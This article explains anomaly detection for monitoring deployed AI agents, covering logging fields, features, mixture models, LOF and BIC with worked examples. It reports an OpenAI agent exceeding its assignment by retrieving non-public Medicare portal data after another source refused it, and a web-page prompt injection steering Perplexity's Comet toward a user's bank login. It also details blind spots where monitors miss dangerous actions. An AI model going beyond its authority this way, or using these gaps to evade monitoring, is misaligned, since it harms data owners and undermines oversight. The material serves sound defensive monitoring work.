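# Anomaly detection for rare dangerous actions by deployed AI agents

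## Unusual actions, dangerous actions and agent logs

Anomaly detection means finding observations that depart from a description of what is normal. Banks use it on card payments, network administrators use it on traffic, and more recently engineers have begun to apply it to AI agents. An agent is an AI system, now usually a large language model with some software around it, that carries out a task by calling tools such as file systems, databases, mail or web browsers. Almost all of these calls are harmless. A very few do serious harm, risk it, or exceed the agent's authority, and no one can list all of those in advance. Engineers can use anomaly detection to look for them without such a list, on the assumption that a dangerous call will often also be unusual, but this is true only some of the time.

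### What an agent log contains

An action is one tool call, with its arguments and the result it returns. A session is the ordered series of actions that an agent takes on one task, which research papers also call a trajectory or a trace. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, write it as σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), where the system starts in state s₀, action a₁ brings it to state s₁, and so on until the task ends.

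The log is the stored record of all this. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes agent logs as semi-structured. Some fields, such as identifiers and the type of each step, have a fixed form that a program can sort and count. Others hold free text, such as the user's question or a document the agent retrieved. The invented log below records a short session in which a company's agent answers a customer's complaint.

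| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | read_ticket | ticket 48213 | "We paid twice in May. The account may be in my husband's name." |
| 09:14:06 | find_customers | surname and postcode from the ticket | 5 record numbers |
| 09:14:09 | read_customers | the 5 record numbers | 5 customer records |
| 09:14:15 | list_payments | one customer, May | two payments of £40 on 3 May |
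| 09:14:31 | send_mail | the customer's address, text of the reply | sent |

Each row is an action, and the five rows together are the session. Suppose the third row held 1,000 record numbers. The agent would still call the same tools in the same order and send the customer the same reply. Only the size of one argument and of its result would show that the agent had read the data of hundreds of people unconnected to the ticket.

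### The company's agent in figures

Suppose this agent runs 100,000 sessions a month. It answers support tickets in four out of five sessions and exports customer data for other departments in the rest. The two tasks differ greatly in how many customer records the agent reads, so it helps to put the counts on a log10 scale, where each step of 1 means ten times as many records.

| | Support sessions | Export sessions |
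|---|---|---|
| Share of all sessions | 80% | 20% |
| Customer records read, typically | about 5 | about 1,000 |
| Mean on the log10 scale | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation on that scale | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Records read in the middle two-thirds of sessions | about 3 to 8 | about 710 to 1,410 |

(The last row assumes that the counts follow a bell curve on the log scale.)

A chart of these sessions has two peaks with almost nothing between them. Each peak is a mode, a distinct pattern of normal behaviour.

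Ten of the month's sessions are dangerous, a prevalence (or base rate) of 0.01%, or one session in 10,000. Two of them, sessions A and B, will be useful later. Session A reads 63 records, which is 1.8 on the log scale. That is far too many for a ticket and far too few for an export, so it falls in the gap between the peaks, where a baseline made of one overall average would score it as middling. Statisticians call this an inlying anomaly. Session B is a support session that reads 1,000 records, which is exactly at the export peak. It is a contextual anomaly because the count looks odd only if you know the agent was supposed to be answering a ticket. In both sessions, the agent reads customer data that its task gave it no authority to read.

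### Unusual and dangerous are separate questions

Whether an action is dangerous depends on its effects and the agent's authority. An action is unusual if it differs from the baseline, the description of normal behaviour that the company compares it with. Neither property implies the other, so there are four cases, in which an action is dangerous, unusual, both or neither.

| | Unusual | Usual |
|---|---|---|
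| **Dangerous** | Session A reads 63 customer records without authority | Every Friday the agent mails an export to a supplier whose contract ended last year |
| **Harmless** | The agent exports 40,000 records, with approval, because the company is moving to a new database | The agent reads 5 records to answer the ticket about the double payment |

Anomaly detection finds dangerous actions only in the top left cell, where actions are both unusual and dangerous. The approved export will also trigger an alert, but a false one. The Friday mail will not trigger an alert, because after a year of weekly sending it is part of the baseline. A good detector would be more likely to flag a week when the mail wasn't sent.

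The company needs a rule to stop the Friday mail, such as one that blocks customer data from going to any address outside the approved list. This rule stops the mail the first time and every time after, however routine the mailing has become. Rules also help with the database move, since the company can register planned work in advance and suppress the alert. But people can't write rules for dangers they haven't thought of, and flagging unusual actions can catch some of these. Neither method catches an unforeseen danger that also looks routine.

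An action's column in the table depends on which sessions the company compares it with. Session B's count of 1,000 is ordinary compared with all of the company's sessions, but extremely unusual compared with support sessions alone.

The rows are also hard to apply, because somebody has to specify what the agent may do. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that many organisations deploy agents without specifying this clearly, so their monitoring checks against an unwritten sense of good behaviour. He said the use of an authorised tool for an unintended purpose is among the things current monitoring is most likely to miss. Monitoring probably cannot detect such use if nobody wrote down the intended purpose.

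The word "anomaly" can mislead because researchers define it in different ways. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) defines an anomaly as any event that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion. This definition includes mistakes that an agent makes every day and can exclude a bizarre route to the right answer. The paper's subclass of "security anomalies" covers operations that violate security policies, access rules or identity constraints, however common those operations are, and is close to what the table calls dangerous. In statistics and older security research, an anomaly is a departure from the baseline, and this is the sense that a detector can measure.

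### From a score to an alert

A detector compares each action or session with the baseline and gives it an anomaly score, which rises as the action or session departs further from normal. The score ranks sessions by how unusual they are and gives no other information about harm. The company picks a threshold and sends every session that scores above it to a reviewer as an alert.

Three proportions describe how well the detector works. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of dangerous cases that it flags. If the month's alerts include eight of the ten dangerous sessions, recall is 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases (99,990 in this example) that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are dangerous cases. It affects reviewers most directly, because the lower it is, the more of their working day they spend on false alarms.

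Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false-positive rate but never lower them. Precision can rise or fall because it depends on how many dangerous and harmless sessions are flagged. With 9,999 harmless sessions for every dangerous one, even a small false-positive rate can make most alerts false.

### From user profiles to system calls

The idea predates AI agents by decades. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection, meant to work for any type of computer or attack. A system built on her model keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, matches each new audit record with the right profile, updates the profile as needed and reports any anomalies. Many later systems followed this model. But it is hard to set a baseline for people's behaviour, because they install programs, take on new duties and change their habits without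 any ill intent.

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) proposed watching programs instead. They chose programs that run with full system privileges, since these can do the most damage and have a narrow, fairly stable range of behaviour. They recorded each program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening or reading a file.

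Their method has two stages. The first slides a short window along traces of normal runs and records in a database which calls follow which, and at what distance. In their example, the normal trace is *open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close*, and the window covers a call and the three calls after it (a lookahead of 3). The second stage slides the same window along a new trace and counts the pairs of calls that are not in the database. If the new trace has *open* in fourth place instead of *mmap*, four pairs are not in the database. A trace of L calls with a lookahead of k contains k(L − (k+1)/2) pairs, here 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the mismatch rate, which serves as an anomaly score, is 4 out of 18, or 22%. The team noted that a working system would also need a threshold, but did not set one.

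They tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers mail. A set of 112 artificial messages produced over 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the database needed only about 1,500 entries. Because normal behaviour was so compact, departures from it were visible. With a window of eleven calls, one attack produced 5.2% abnormal sequences, and four runs of a second attack produced between 1.7% and 5.3%. A third attack, which abused an old mail alias, produced only 0.3%.

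The team also traced a forwarding loop, in which two accounts keep passing the same mail back and forth. This is a configuration mistake rather than an attack, though it can slow machines down. The loop scored 2.3%, so any threshold low enough to catch the alias attack would also have flagged the loop. These are single typical traces from a preliminary study, but they show that the bottom left cell of the table already had an example in the first experiments of this kind.

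The same paper gives examples for the top right cell. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss attacks in which an intruder seizes a file just before a privileged program restricts access to it, because the program keeps making its normal calls. They also expected to miss an intruder who logs in with another user's account.

### What the detector learns from

Forrest and colleagues trained their detector only on normal runs, although they had seen attacks, so it could in principle react to any kind of attack. Such a detector depends on how well its training examples cover legitimate behaviour. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected examples by deliberately exercising as many normal uses of a program as possible and by tracing it in live use. The deliberate method produces data free of attacks and covers rare legitimate actions.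 Live traces show what people really do, but may include an unnoticed attack.

A detector can also learn from labelled examples of both normal and dangerous behaviour. *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997) extended Forrest's work by applying machine learning to normal and intrusion traces of sendmail, and reported that its methods separated all the abnormal runs in a set of test traces from the normal ones. Labels help a great deal when future attacks resemble past ones. The company in the example could collect at most ten labelled dangerous sessions a month, and only if it found all ten.

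The remaining option is to train on the unlabeled log and assume that dangerous sessions are too rare to affect the baseline. This is probably true of ten scattered sessions in 100,000, but if the ten closely resemble one another, they may form a small cluster that the detector learns as another normal pattern. A company that trains on "last month's normal sessions" is usually relying on this assumption, since nobody has read all 100,000 sessions to check that they were normal.

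### From system calls to agents

A tool call resembles a system call in that a running system acts on the outside world through it. However, Forrest and colleagues expected stable sequences of system calls because the code of most programs is static and the calls sit at fixed places in it. An agent has no such fixed code path. A language model chooses each call, so the same ticket handled twice may produce two different orders of actions. Wang, Pei and colleagues argue on similar grounds that established log-based methods are inadequate for failures peculiar to agents, such as plans built on hallucinated steps. Their objection is stronger for errors of reasoning than for bulk reading of customer records, because the number of records read appears in the log.

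The 1996 method also ignored the arguments of each call. If the company applied it to the names of its agent's tools, a session B with the same five steps as the log above would produce no mismatches.

An incident from June 2026 is an example of what such a log has to show. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI had assigned the agent to research public medical spending for an internal evaluation, not for a customer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public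 and non-public data. OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records.

The portal's operators did not notice the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company notified the Australian agency on 10 September. The government has since said it will require AI companies to report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

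The session was dangerous by the table's definition because the agent exceeded its authority, whether or not it did any damage. It is harder to say how unusual the session was. Arora argued that a monitoring system should treat a refusal followed by a second attempt along another route as a red flag. He may be right about this session, but an agent that researches public statistics probably runs into dead links and login pages regularly and tries another source each time, which is often what its user wants. The refusal and the retry would then be weak evidence by themselves. The stronger evidence was that the second route led to internal program files and settings on the server. A detector could use that evidence only if the log kept the arguments and results of each call along with the name of the tool.

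## Choosing what to record and what to score

Before the agent runs, a company has to decide what to log, because it can't recover unlogged arguments or results later. It must then choose what to score (single actions, sessions or all of its agents together) and which properties to turn into numbers.

### The fields of an action log

The table gives a full record for the third action in the ticket log.

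| Field | Entry | Detectors that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:09 | Those that look for bursts of activity or slow changes over weeks |
| Session and step number | session 7305, step 3 | Those that score the order of actions |
| Agent and user | support agent 2, the customer who wrote in | Those that compare an agent or user with its own past |
| Task | support ticket 48213 | Those that look for contextual anomalies such as session B |
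| Tool | read_customers | Those that look for rare tools or rare orders of tools |
| Arguments | 5 record numbers | Those that score single actions |
| Result | 5 customer records, no error | Those that score single actions, or retries after a refusal |
| Permission used | read access to the customer table | Rules on authority, and detectors of rarely used permissions |
| Model version | name and release date | Those that look for slow changes, to separate a model update from other causes |

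Existing standards cover part of this list. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of an open standard for monitoring data, recommends recording the model's name and the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), but makes recording the messages optional. In its example of a tool call, the response repeats the call's identifier, so a program can match the two even when several calls overlap.

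Permissions are harder to get. Wang and colleagues surveyed 90 studies of agent logs and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep permissions or the agent's reasoning. A program can read timings from the running system, but somebody has to link each permission to the action that used it. Even a linked permission shows only what the access system allowed, which can be much more than the task required. If the support agent may read the whole customer table, the permission entry is the same whether the agent reads five records or 1,000.

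The fields worth recording depend on the task. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reached this conclusion after testing whether logs are good enough to diagnose the origin of agent failures. It masked seven groups of fields and measured what each contributed.

### Cost and privacy

Computing power is a small part of the cost. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a median of 674 microseconds to produce the measurements for one agent step. If the company's sessions average five actions, the measurements take less than six minutes of computing time a month.

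Storage costs more. Monitoring software usually divides a run into spans, each covering one piece of work such as a model call or a tool call. A typical run has between tens and a few hundred spans, according to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which gives an example with 64. At 64 per session, the company would store 6.4 million spans a month. If it also kept every result in full, its 20,000 export sessions would copy about 20 million customer records into the log each month, giving a thief a second place to steal customer data from.

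Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that a bank can't afford to log every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They want companies to log in less detail and to monitor the riskiest agents most heavily. They also cite network engineers, who keep costs down by sampling, for example by logging one packet in 1,000. Sampling works for measuring traffic but not for finding rare sessions. If the company kept one session in 1,000, it would have 100 sessions a month, with only a 1% chance of including any of the ten dangerous ones.

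A company would do better to keep a short record of every action and the full text of only some. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a similar saving at Anthropic, whose "constitutional classifiers" screen a model's outputs for policy violations. Anthropic cut the extra computing these classifiers required from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. But a company can't go back to text it has thrown away. If it deletes its full records after 30 days, it could not trace a session like the Medicare one as late as OpenAI did.

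Privacy is another reason to leave text out. An earlier OpenTelemetry document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires any software that captures prompts and responses to let its users turn this off, and lists data privacy first among the reasons. One compromise, in the log format of *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), is to store a short preview of a call's arguments or a SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of the text. Identical arguments have the same hash, so the logs can still be used to detect repetition. But a hash doesn't show whether a list contained five record numbers or 1,000, so a detector would miss session B. The company should log the number of records before hashing the list. A plain hash also protects short values poorly, because anyone can hash all 100,000 possible five-digit ticket numbers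 and look for a match.

Private text is hard to remove once it has been published. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) published 1,187 records of how people had configured their agents as part of *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods that catch agent failures. Some of the task descriptions contained contact details, so the team removed the descriptions from the current release, but anyone can still read them in earlier versions through the repository's public history. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding, before logging starts, what a log will contain, who can read it and how long it will be kept.

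### What a tool gateway can record

Many companies route their agents' tool calls through a gateway, a server that passes each call to the right tool and returns the result. Logging there is convenient because one gateway can cover agents from several suppliers, and an agent can't edit the log unless it breaks into the gateway. The gateway can record the time, tool, arguments and result of each call, and the account that made it. It normally has no access to the user's request, the agent's instructions or the agent's reasoning, and it doesn't record actions that bypass it, such as commands the agent runs on its own machine.

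If the agent mails a customer's payment history to an accountant, the gateway's record is the same whether the customer requested this or an instruction hidden in an attached document prompted it. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a real attack in which text hidden on a web page directed Perplexity's Comet, a web-browsing agent, to go to the user's banking site and extract login details. A gateway that handled Comet's web requests could have recorded the page and then the visit to the bank, but a reviewer would have had to infer that the page had caused the visit.

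Wang and colleagues found that logs taken at such boundaries usually need extra work to match each call to an agent and a task, and that few systems combine them with logs from inside the agent. The most important field for the company to add is the task, which should come from the ticketing system because an agent that is misusing its access may also report the wrong task. With that field added, the company can see from the gateway log alone that session B read 1,000 records for a single ticket.

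Some evidence suggests that a detector may not need data from inside the model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested the value of token surprisal, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing. Removing token surprisal changed the AUROC by 0.000 in the four datasets that included it. The paper concludes that a deployment needs structured tool results rather than the model's probabilities. However, the test was about failures, and an agent can succeed at something it had no authority to do. The test also doesn't show how much the agent's written reasoning would add.

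### Actions, sessions and the whole fleet

A detector that scores single actions can respond fastest. It can hold a call until it has a score, which matters most when the effect is irreversible. It can also catch one bad call in a long session. If an agent makes 300 ordinary calls and one that deletes the only backup of a database, the session's totals barely change, and an average over its steps hides the deletion.

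Other dangers appear only when the detector adds actions together. Suppose session A read its 63 records in 13 calls, none for more than five records. Each call would be normal for a support ticket, and only the session's total would fall in the gap between the two peaks. The company can update the total after every call instead of waiting for the session to end. By the fifth or sixth call, the count would already be odd for a ticket, though the evidence would be weaker than at the end.

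The largest unit is the fleet, meaning all of the company's agents and sessions over some period. In another month, for example, 40 support sessions might each read five records and mail them to the same outside address. Each session would have a normal count and a normal order of steps. The company would have to group its sessions by recipient to see that 200 customers' records went to one place. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe a related problem in which one agent's work triggers another's and no screen shows the whole chain of tools. They compiled their list of threats with the help of generative AI, and this entry describes a possibility rather than an incident. Still, a company can prepare for it with little work by having each agent pass on the identifier of the session that called it.

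Scoring at all three levels takes little extra work once the log exists, but each level produces its own false alarms. The company also has to decide how quickly it needs to detect a dangerous action. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. A weekly check of the fleet would be far too slow for an incident like this.

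### Turning an action into numbers

Most detectors work only on numbers, so a program has to convert each log record into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. The third action in the ticket log is shown below in two versions, the harmless one and the one in session B.

| Feature | Harmless read | Session B's read |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, one column for each of the five in the log | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
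| Records requested, log10 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Seconds since the previous action, log10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actions so far in the session | 3 | 3 |
| Errors so far in the session | 0 | 0 |
| Task is a support ticket (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 |
| Target holds personal data (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 |
| Action changes data or sends it out (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 |

Session B's vector is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 3.0, 0.5, 3, 0, 1, 1, 0). It differs from the harmless one only in the sixth number.

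The first five columns identify the tool with a one-hot encoding, which has no column for a tool that the company adds later. The sixth is an argument value. Whoever writes the program to extract it has to know that the list holds customer numbers and that its length matters.

Counts and rates are easier to compute. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026), a paper on software engineering agents, tracks how fast an agent uses tokens, how densely it calls tools and how much of its work consists of retries. It also records the status each tool returns, which helps distinguish an agent's mistake from a fault in its environment, such as a database outage that causes a burst of retries.

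A simple count, such as the length of a run, can be surprisingly informative. Zhao and colleagues scored 376 runs by coding agents, half of which had failed, and the failed runs tended to be shorter. A flexible curve fitted to run length alone reached an AUROC of 0.824. Adding features about how the steps depended on one another gave 0.818, so there was no sign that they helped. On 660 airline and retail customer-service runs, the same features raised the AUROC from 0.629 to 0.674. The company would have to find out which case its own agent resembles.

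Length alone still gave 0.794 when only the first quarter of each coding run was scored. A live detector couldn't use length in the same way, since nobody knows during a run when a quarter of it is over. Timing features are safer if they use only past events, like the seconds since the previous action.

The last two columns describe the target, and people have to assign these labels for each tool and each table. The labels matter more as agents do more than read. Srikumar and Nguyen put the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or make payments at 65% in February 2026, up from 27% in November 2024. Irreversible actions still seem to be rare. Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of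 them had irreversible consequences, such as messages to outside recipients.

However, the support agent sends such messages all day, so an irreversible action is normal for it and would not raise the anomaly score. The company would do better to record sensitivity and reversibility separately from the score and use them to decide which alerts a reviewer opens first.

Free text needs another method, such as a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, usually so that similar texts get similar lists. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes each step with 43 numbers, 32 of which are an embedding. The others cover the action, its delay, the length of its output, errors and token surprisal. In the first version, the embedded text left out tool results. The second version added them so that a corrupted result could affect the embedding,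 and a later one added eight more numbers, including a measure of how closely a step resembles the task.

Adding columns unrelated to the danger can make a detector worse. Session A's 63 records are 5.5 standard deviations above the mean for support sessions (1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1, divided by 0.2). Suppose the detector scores a session by squaring each column's deviation and adding the squares. With the record count alone, session A scores about 30, and a harmless support session would almost never score that high by chance. With 32 more columns that vary independently on a bell curve and have nothing to do with the danger, session A scores about 62 on average, but the extra columns add so much noise that roughly 130 of the month's 80,000 support sessions would score at least as high.

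### Features limit what any detector can find

If the company left out the number of records requested, the two vectors in the table would be identical. Every detector would then give both actions the same score, no matter how sophisticated it was or how much data it had learned from. Similarly, if a set of features has the same distribution in dangerous and harmless cases, a detector using only those features flags the same share of each at any threshold, so its recall equals its false-positive rate.

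Zhao and colleagues built an example of this into CatchBench. They began with 82 successful runs by coding agents, in which a step often depends on an earlier one, for instance because it uses a file that the earlier step changed. In a copy of each run, they redirected one dependency from the latest event on a file to an earlier event, as if the agent had worked from an out-of-date version. The step still has the same number of dependencies, but the redirected one has a longer span, which is the distance back to the event the step depends on.

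Their main detector computes a z-score for each step t:

z = (span of step t − mean span of the earlier steps) ÷ standard deviation of those spans

If the earlier spans were 1, 2, 1 and 2, the mean would be 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5. Redirecting the next step from a span of 1 to a span of 4 would raise its z-score from −1 to 5. The detector uses only steps that have already happened, so it could run live. It flags a run if the run's highest z-score passes a threshold. The team set the threshold to flag about 5% or 10% of the 82 unaltered runs. With so few runs, they could not match those targets exactly, so the table gives the actual rates.

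| Detector | Faulty runs flagged (5% target) | Sound runs flagged | Faulty runs flagged (10% target) | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dependencies | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| z-score of the span | 6.1% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Span itself | 12.2% | 6.1% | 15.9% | 11.0% |

The count detector necessarily flags faulty and sound runs equally often. The z-score did no better, even though the redirection changes the span. When the team repeated the injection with five random seeds, the z-score caught an average of 5.4% of faulty runs at the lower target and 12.4% at the higher one, compared with 9.8% and 15.1% for the span. The z-score may perform poorly because the standard deviation is unreliable after only a few steps, so sound runs also produce high peaks, which raise the threshold.

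These figures don't show whether the z-score is a worse choice than the plain span. At the 5% target the two differ by five runs out of 82, and the team published no confidence intervals. The team also doesn't count any of the test as evidence about detectors, because the editing left a mark that a real out-of-date read wouldn't have. A check that looks only for this mark finds the altered step in all 82 runs. None of this affects the result for the count detector, which follows from the arithmetic.

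A company can do the same arithmetic before it builds anything. It can write down a dangerous action and the most similar harmless one, compute the features of both, and check that at least one feature differs.

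## Describing normal behaviour that has several modes

Once a program has turned each session into numbers, the company needs a baseline to compare them with. The simplest baseline is an average and a standard deviation. The record counts for the company's agent have two peaks, so this baseline ranks sessions in the wrong order.

### One average for two kinds of work

On the log10 scale, the mean of all sessions is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.16, or about 14 records. This is more than most support sessions read and far fewer than any export. The variance is the spread within each task plus the spread that comes from the gap between the tasks:

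0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.15² + 0.8 × 0.2 × (3.0 − 0.7)² = 0.032 + 0.0045 + 0.846 ≈ 0.88

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.94. The gap accounts for 96% of the variance, so the standard deviation is a poor measure of how much sessions vary within either task.

| Session | Records read | log10 | Standard deviations from the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support session | 5 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
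| Session A | 63 | 1.8 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary export | 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.96 |

Session A looks more normal than an ordinary export. If the counts follow bell curves within each task, about 35,000 harmless sessions score higher than session A. These are the roughly 15,000 support sessions that read three records or fewer and all 20,000 exports. Any threshold low enough to flag session A also flags all of them.

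With several features, the usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for features that rise and fall together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the session's feature vector, μ is the vector of means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the number of records and the file size in export sessions have a correlation of 0.8. A session two standard deviations high on both has a distance of only 2.1, because exports with more records usually produce larger files. A session two standard deviations high on records and two low on file size has a distance of 6.3, and a reviewer might want to check whether some of the data was sent somewhere else.

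However, the distance is still measured from a single centre. Hyndman and Frazier (2026) point out in *Anomaly detection using surprisals* that ranking observations by distance from a centre gives the same order as ranking them by how low their density is when the data have a single symmetric peak, but not when the data are skewed or have several peaks.

### A separate curve for each mode

A Gaussian mixture gives each mode its own bell curve and adds the curves together. Pang and Li (2022), in *On the Connection of Generative Models and Discriminative Models for Anomaly Detection*, set out the density, which in the notation used here is:

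f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · exp(−Dⱼ(x)² / 2) / √((2π)ᵈ |Σⱼ|)

The weight wⱼ is the share of sessions in mode j, Dⱼ is the Mahalanobis distance from that mode's centre, and d is the number of features. The determinant |Σⱼ| grows with the width of the mode. Expectation maximisation is the usual way to fit the curves. It estimates how likely each session is to belong to each mode, recomputes the modes from those estimates, and repeats until the values barely change.

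The anomaly score is the surprisal, s(x) = −ln f(x). It is measured in nats, and each extra nat means the density is lower by a factor of about 2.7. The surprisal can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

| Session | One Gaussian | Two-part mixture | Curve for the session's own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support session | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Ordinary export | 2.8 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
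| Session A | 1.1 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| Session B | 2.8 | 0.6 | 65.4 |

Session A lies 5.5 standard deviations above the support centre and 8 below the export centre, so the mixture gives it a very high score. If harmless sessions followed the two curves exactly, a harmless session would score that high about once in 15 years. Real counts usually have thicker tails than a bell curve, so such scores would occur more often. Hyndman and Frazier advise assuming tails that are too thick rather than too thin, because in their simulations assuming overly thick tails did little harm, while the error from assuming overly thin ones persisted even in large samples.

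The mixture does not distinguish session B from an ordinary export, because both have exactly the same score. Comparing each session only with others on the same task, as in the last column, solves this. Choosing these groups is harder for the company, because smaller groups have less data.

### Comparing a session with its neighbours

A company can also avoid describing the modes at all. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares how crowded a session's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. For a chosen number of neighbours k, the calculation is:

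- dₖ(o) = the distance from session o to its kth nearest neighbour
- r(x, o) = the larger of dₖ(o) and the distance between x and o
- ρ(x) = 1 ÷ (the average of r(x, o) over the k nearest neighbours o of x)
- LOF(x) = the average of ρ(o) ÷ ρ(x) over the same neighbours

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 means that a session is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. If session A lies 0.4 from its neighbours on the log scale and they lie 0.05 from theirs, its LOF is about 8.

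The method's weakness is that k is hard to choose. If ten dangerous sessions resemble one another and k is 5, each has five close neighbours among the other nine and scores about 1, as a normal session would. A larger k avoids this, but nobody knows in advance how many similar dangerous sessions the log contains.

### A test on data with two peaks

Hyndman and Frazier ran a simulation that closely resembles the problem of session A. They generated 500 data sets of 1,000 points each. In each set, they drew 990 points from two equal bell curves centred on −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The other ten were inlying anomalies, drawn from a narrow curve centred on 0, in the gap between the peaks.

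They converted each surprisal into the probability of an observation at least as surprising, and flagged points where this probability was 1% or less. They estimated it in two ways. The empirical method uses the share of points with a surprisal at least as high. The other method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the highest 10% of surprisals. For comparison, they ran LOF with k = 50 and the Hampel identifier, which compares each point's distance from the median with the typical distance.

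| Method | Inlying anomalies found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted mixture, empirical | 87.4% | 0.1% |
| True mixture, empirical | 88.1% | 0.1% |
| Fitted mixture, Pareto tail | 95.9% | 0.3% |
| True mixture, Pareto tail | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| LOF | 51.4% | 0.5% |
| Hampel identifier | 0% | 0% |

The Hampel identifier failed for the same reason as the single Gaussian. The median is near 0, where the anomalies are, and the two peaks make the estimated spread so large that the method flags only points about 15 or more from the median. LOF found about half of the anomalies with k = 50, but almost none in a preliminary run with k = 5 and k = 10. The empirical method could flag only about ten points in each data set, and some of those were extreme points on the outer edges of the peaks.

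This test was easier for the mixtures than a company's data would be. The normal data followed two bell curves, and the fitted model also used two. Anomalies made up 1% of the data, 100 times the share of dangerous sessions in the company's log. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the company would get about 300 false alerts a month and at most ten real ones.

The same study includes real data with two peaks, from 2,097 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. Short eruptions usually come before short waits, and long eruptions before long waits. The mixture flagged three eruptions of 170 to 180 seconds that came before waits of about an hour. Neither figure is extreme, but the combination is rare. A company could use the same method to find an agent session that read few records but produced a file unusually large for that number of records.

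Neural networks can also miss inlying anomalies. Many detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation and rebuilds it, and take the rebuilding error as the anomaly score. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, tested this score on sensor data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed. They made 1,000 artificial observations by averaging pairs of normal ones from different operating modes. The rebuilding error had an AUROC of 0.08, so the network usually rebuilt the artificial observations better than the real ones. A mixture density fitted to the compressed data scored 0.72. The test used a single training run, but a plausible explanation is that a network that can rebuild two modes can often rebuild points between them.

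### Choosing the number of modes

The company knows about two tasks, but one task may need several curves. Support tickets about shared family accounts, for instance, may involve more records than other tickets. A common way to choose the number is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of figures the program estimates, n is the number of sessions, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture. The company picks the number of modes with the lowest BIC. With one feature, each extra mode adds three figures (a weight, a mean and a standard deviation). For 100,000 sessions, an extra mode lowers the BIC only if it reduces the total surprisal by more than 3 × 11.5 ÷ 2, or about 17 nats.

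A cluster of dangerous sessions can easily meet that threshold. Suppose all ten in a month resemble session A, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around 63 records. Giving them their own curve lowers their average surprisal from 14.7 to about 7.6 nats, a total reduction of about 70 nats. Selecting the model by BIC would therefore add the curve, and the baseline would include the dangerous sessions as a small mode of normal work. BIC measures how well the curves fit the data, not whether the work they describe is legitimate, so somebody should read a few sessions from every small mode to find out what the agent was doing.

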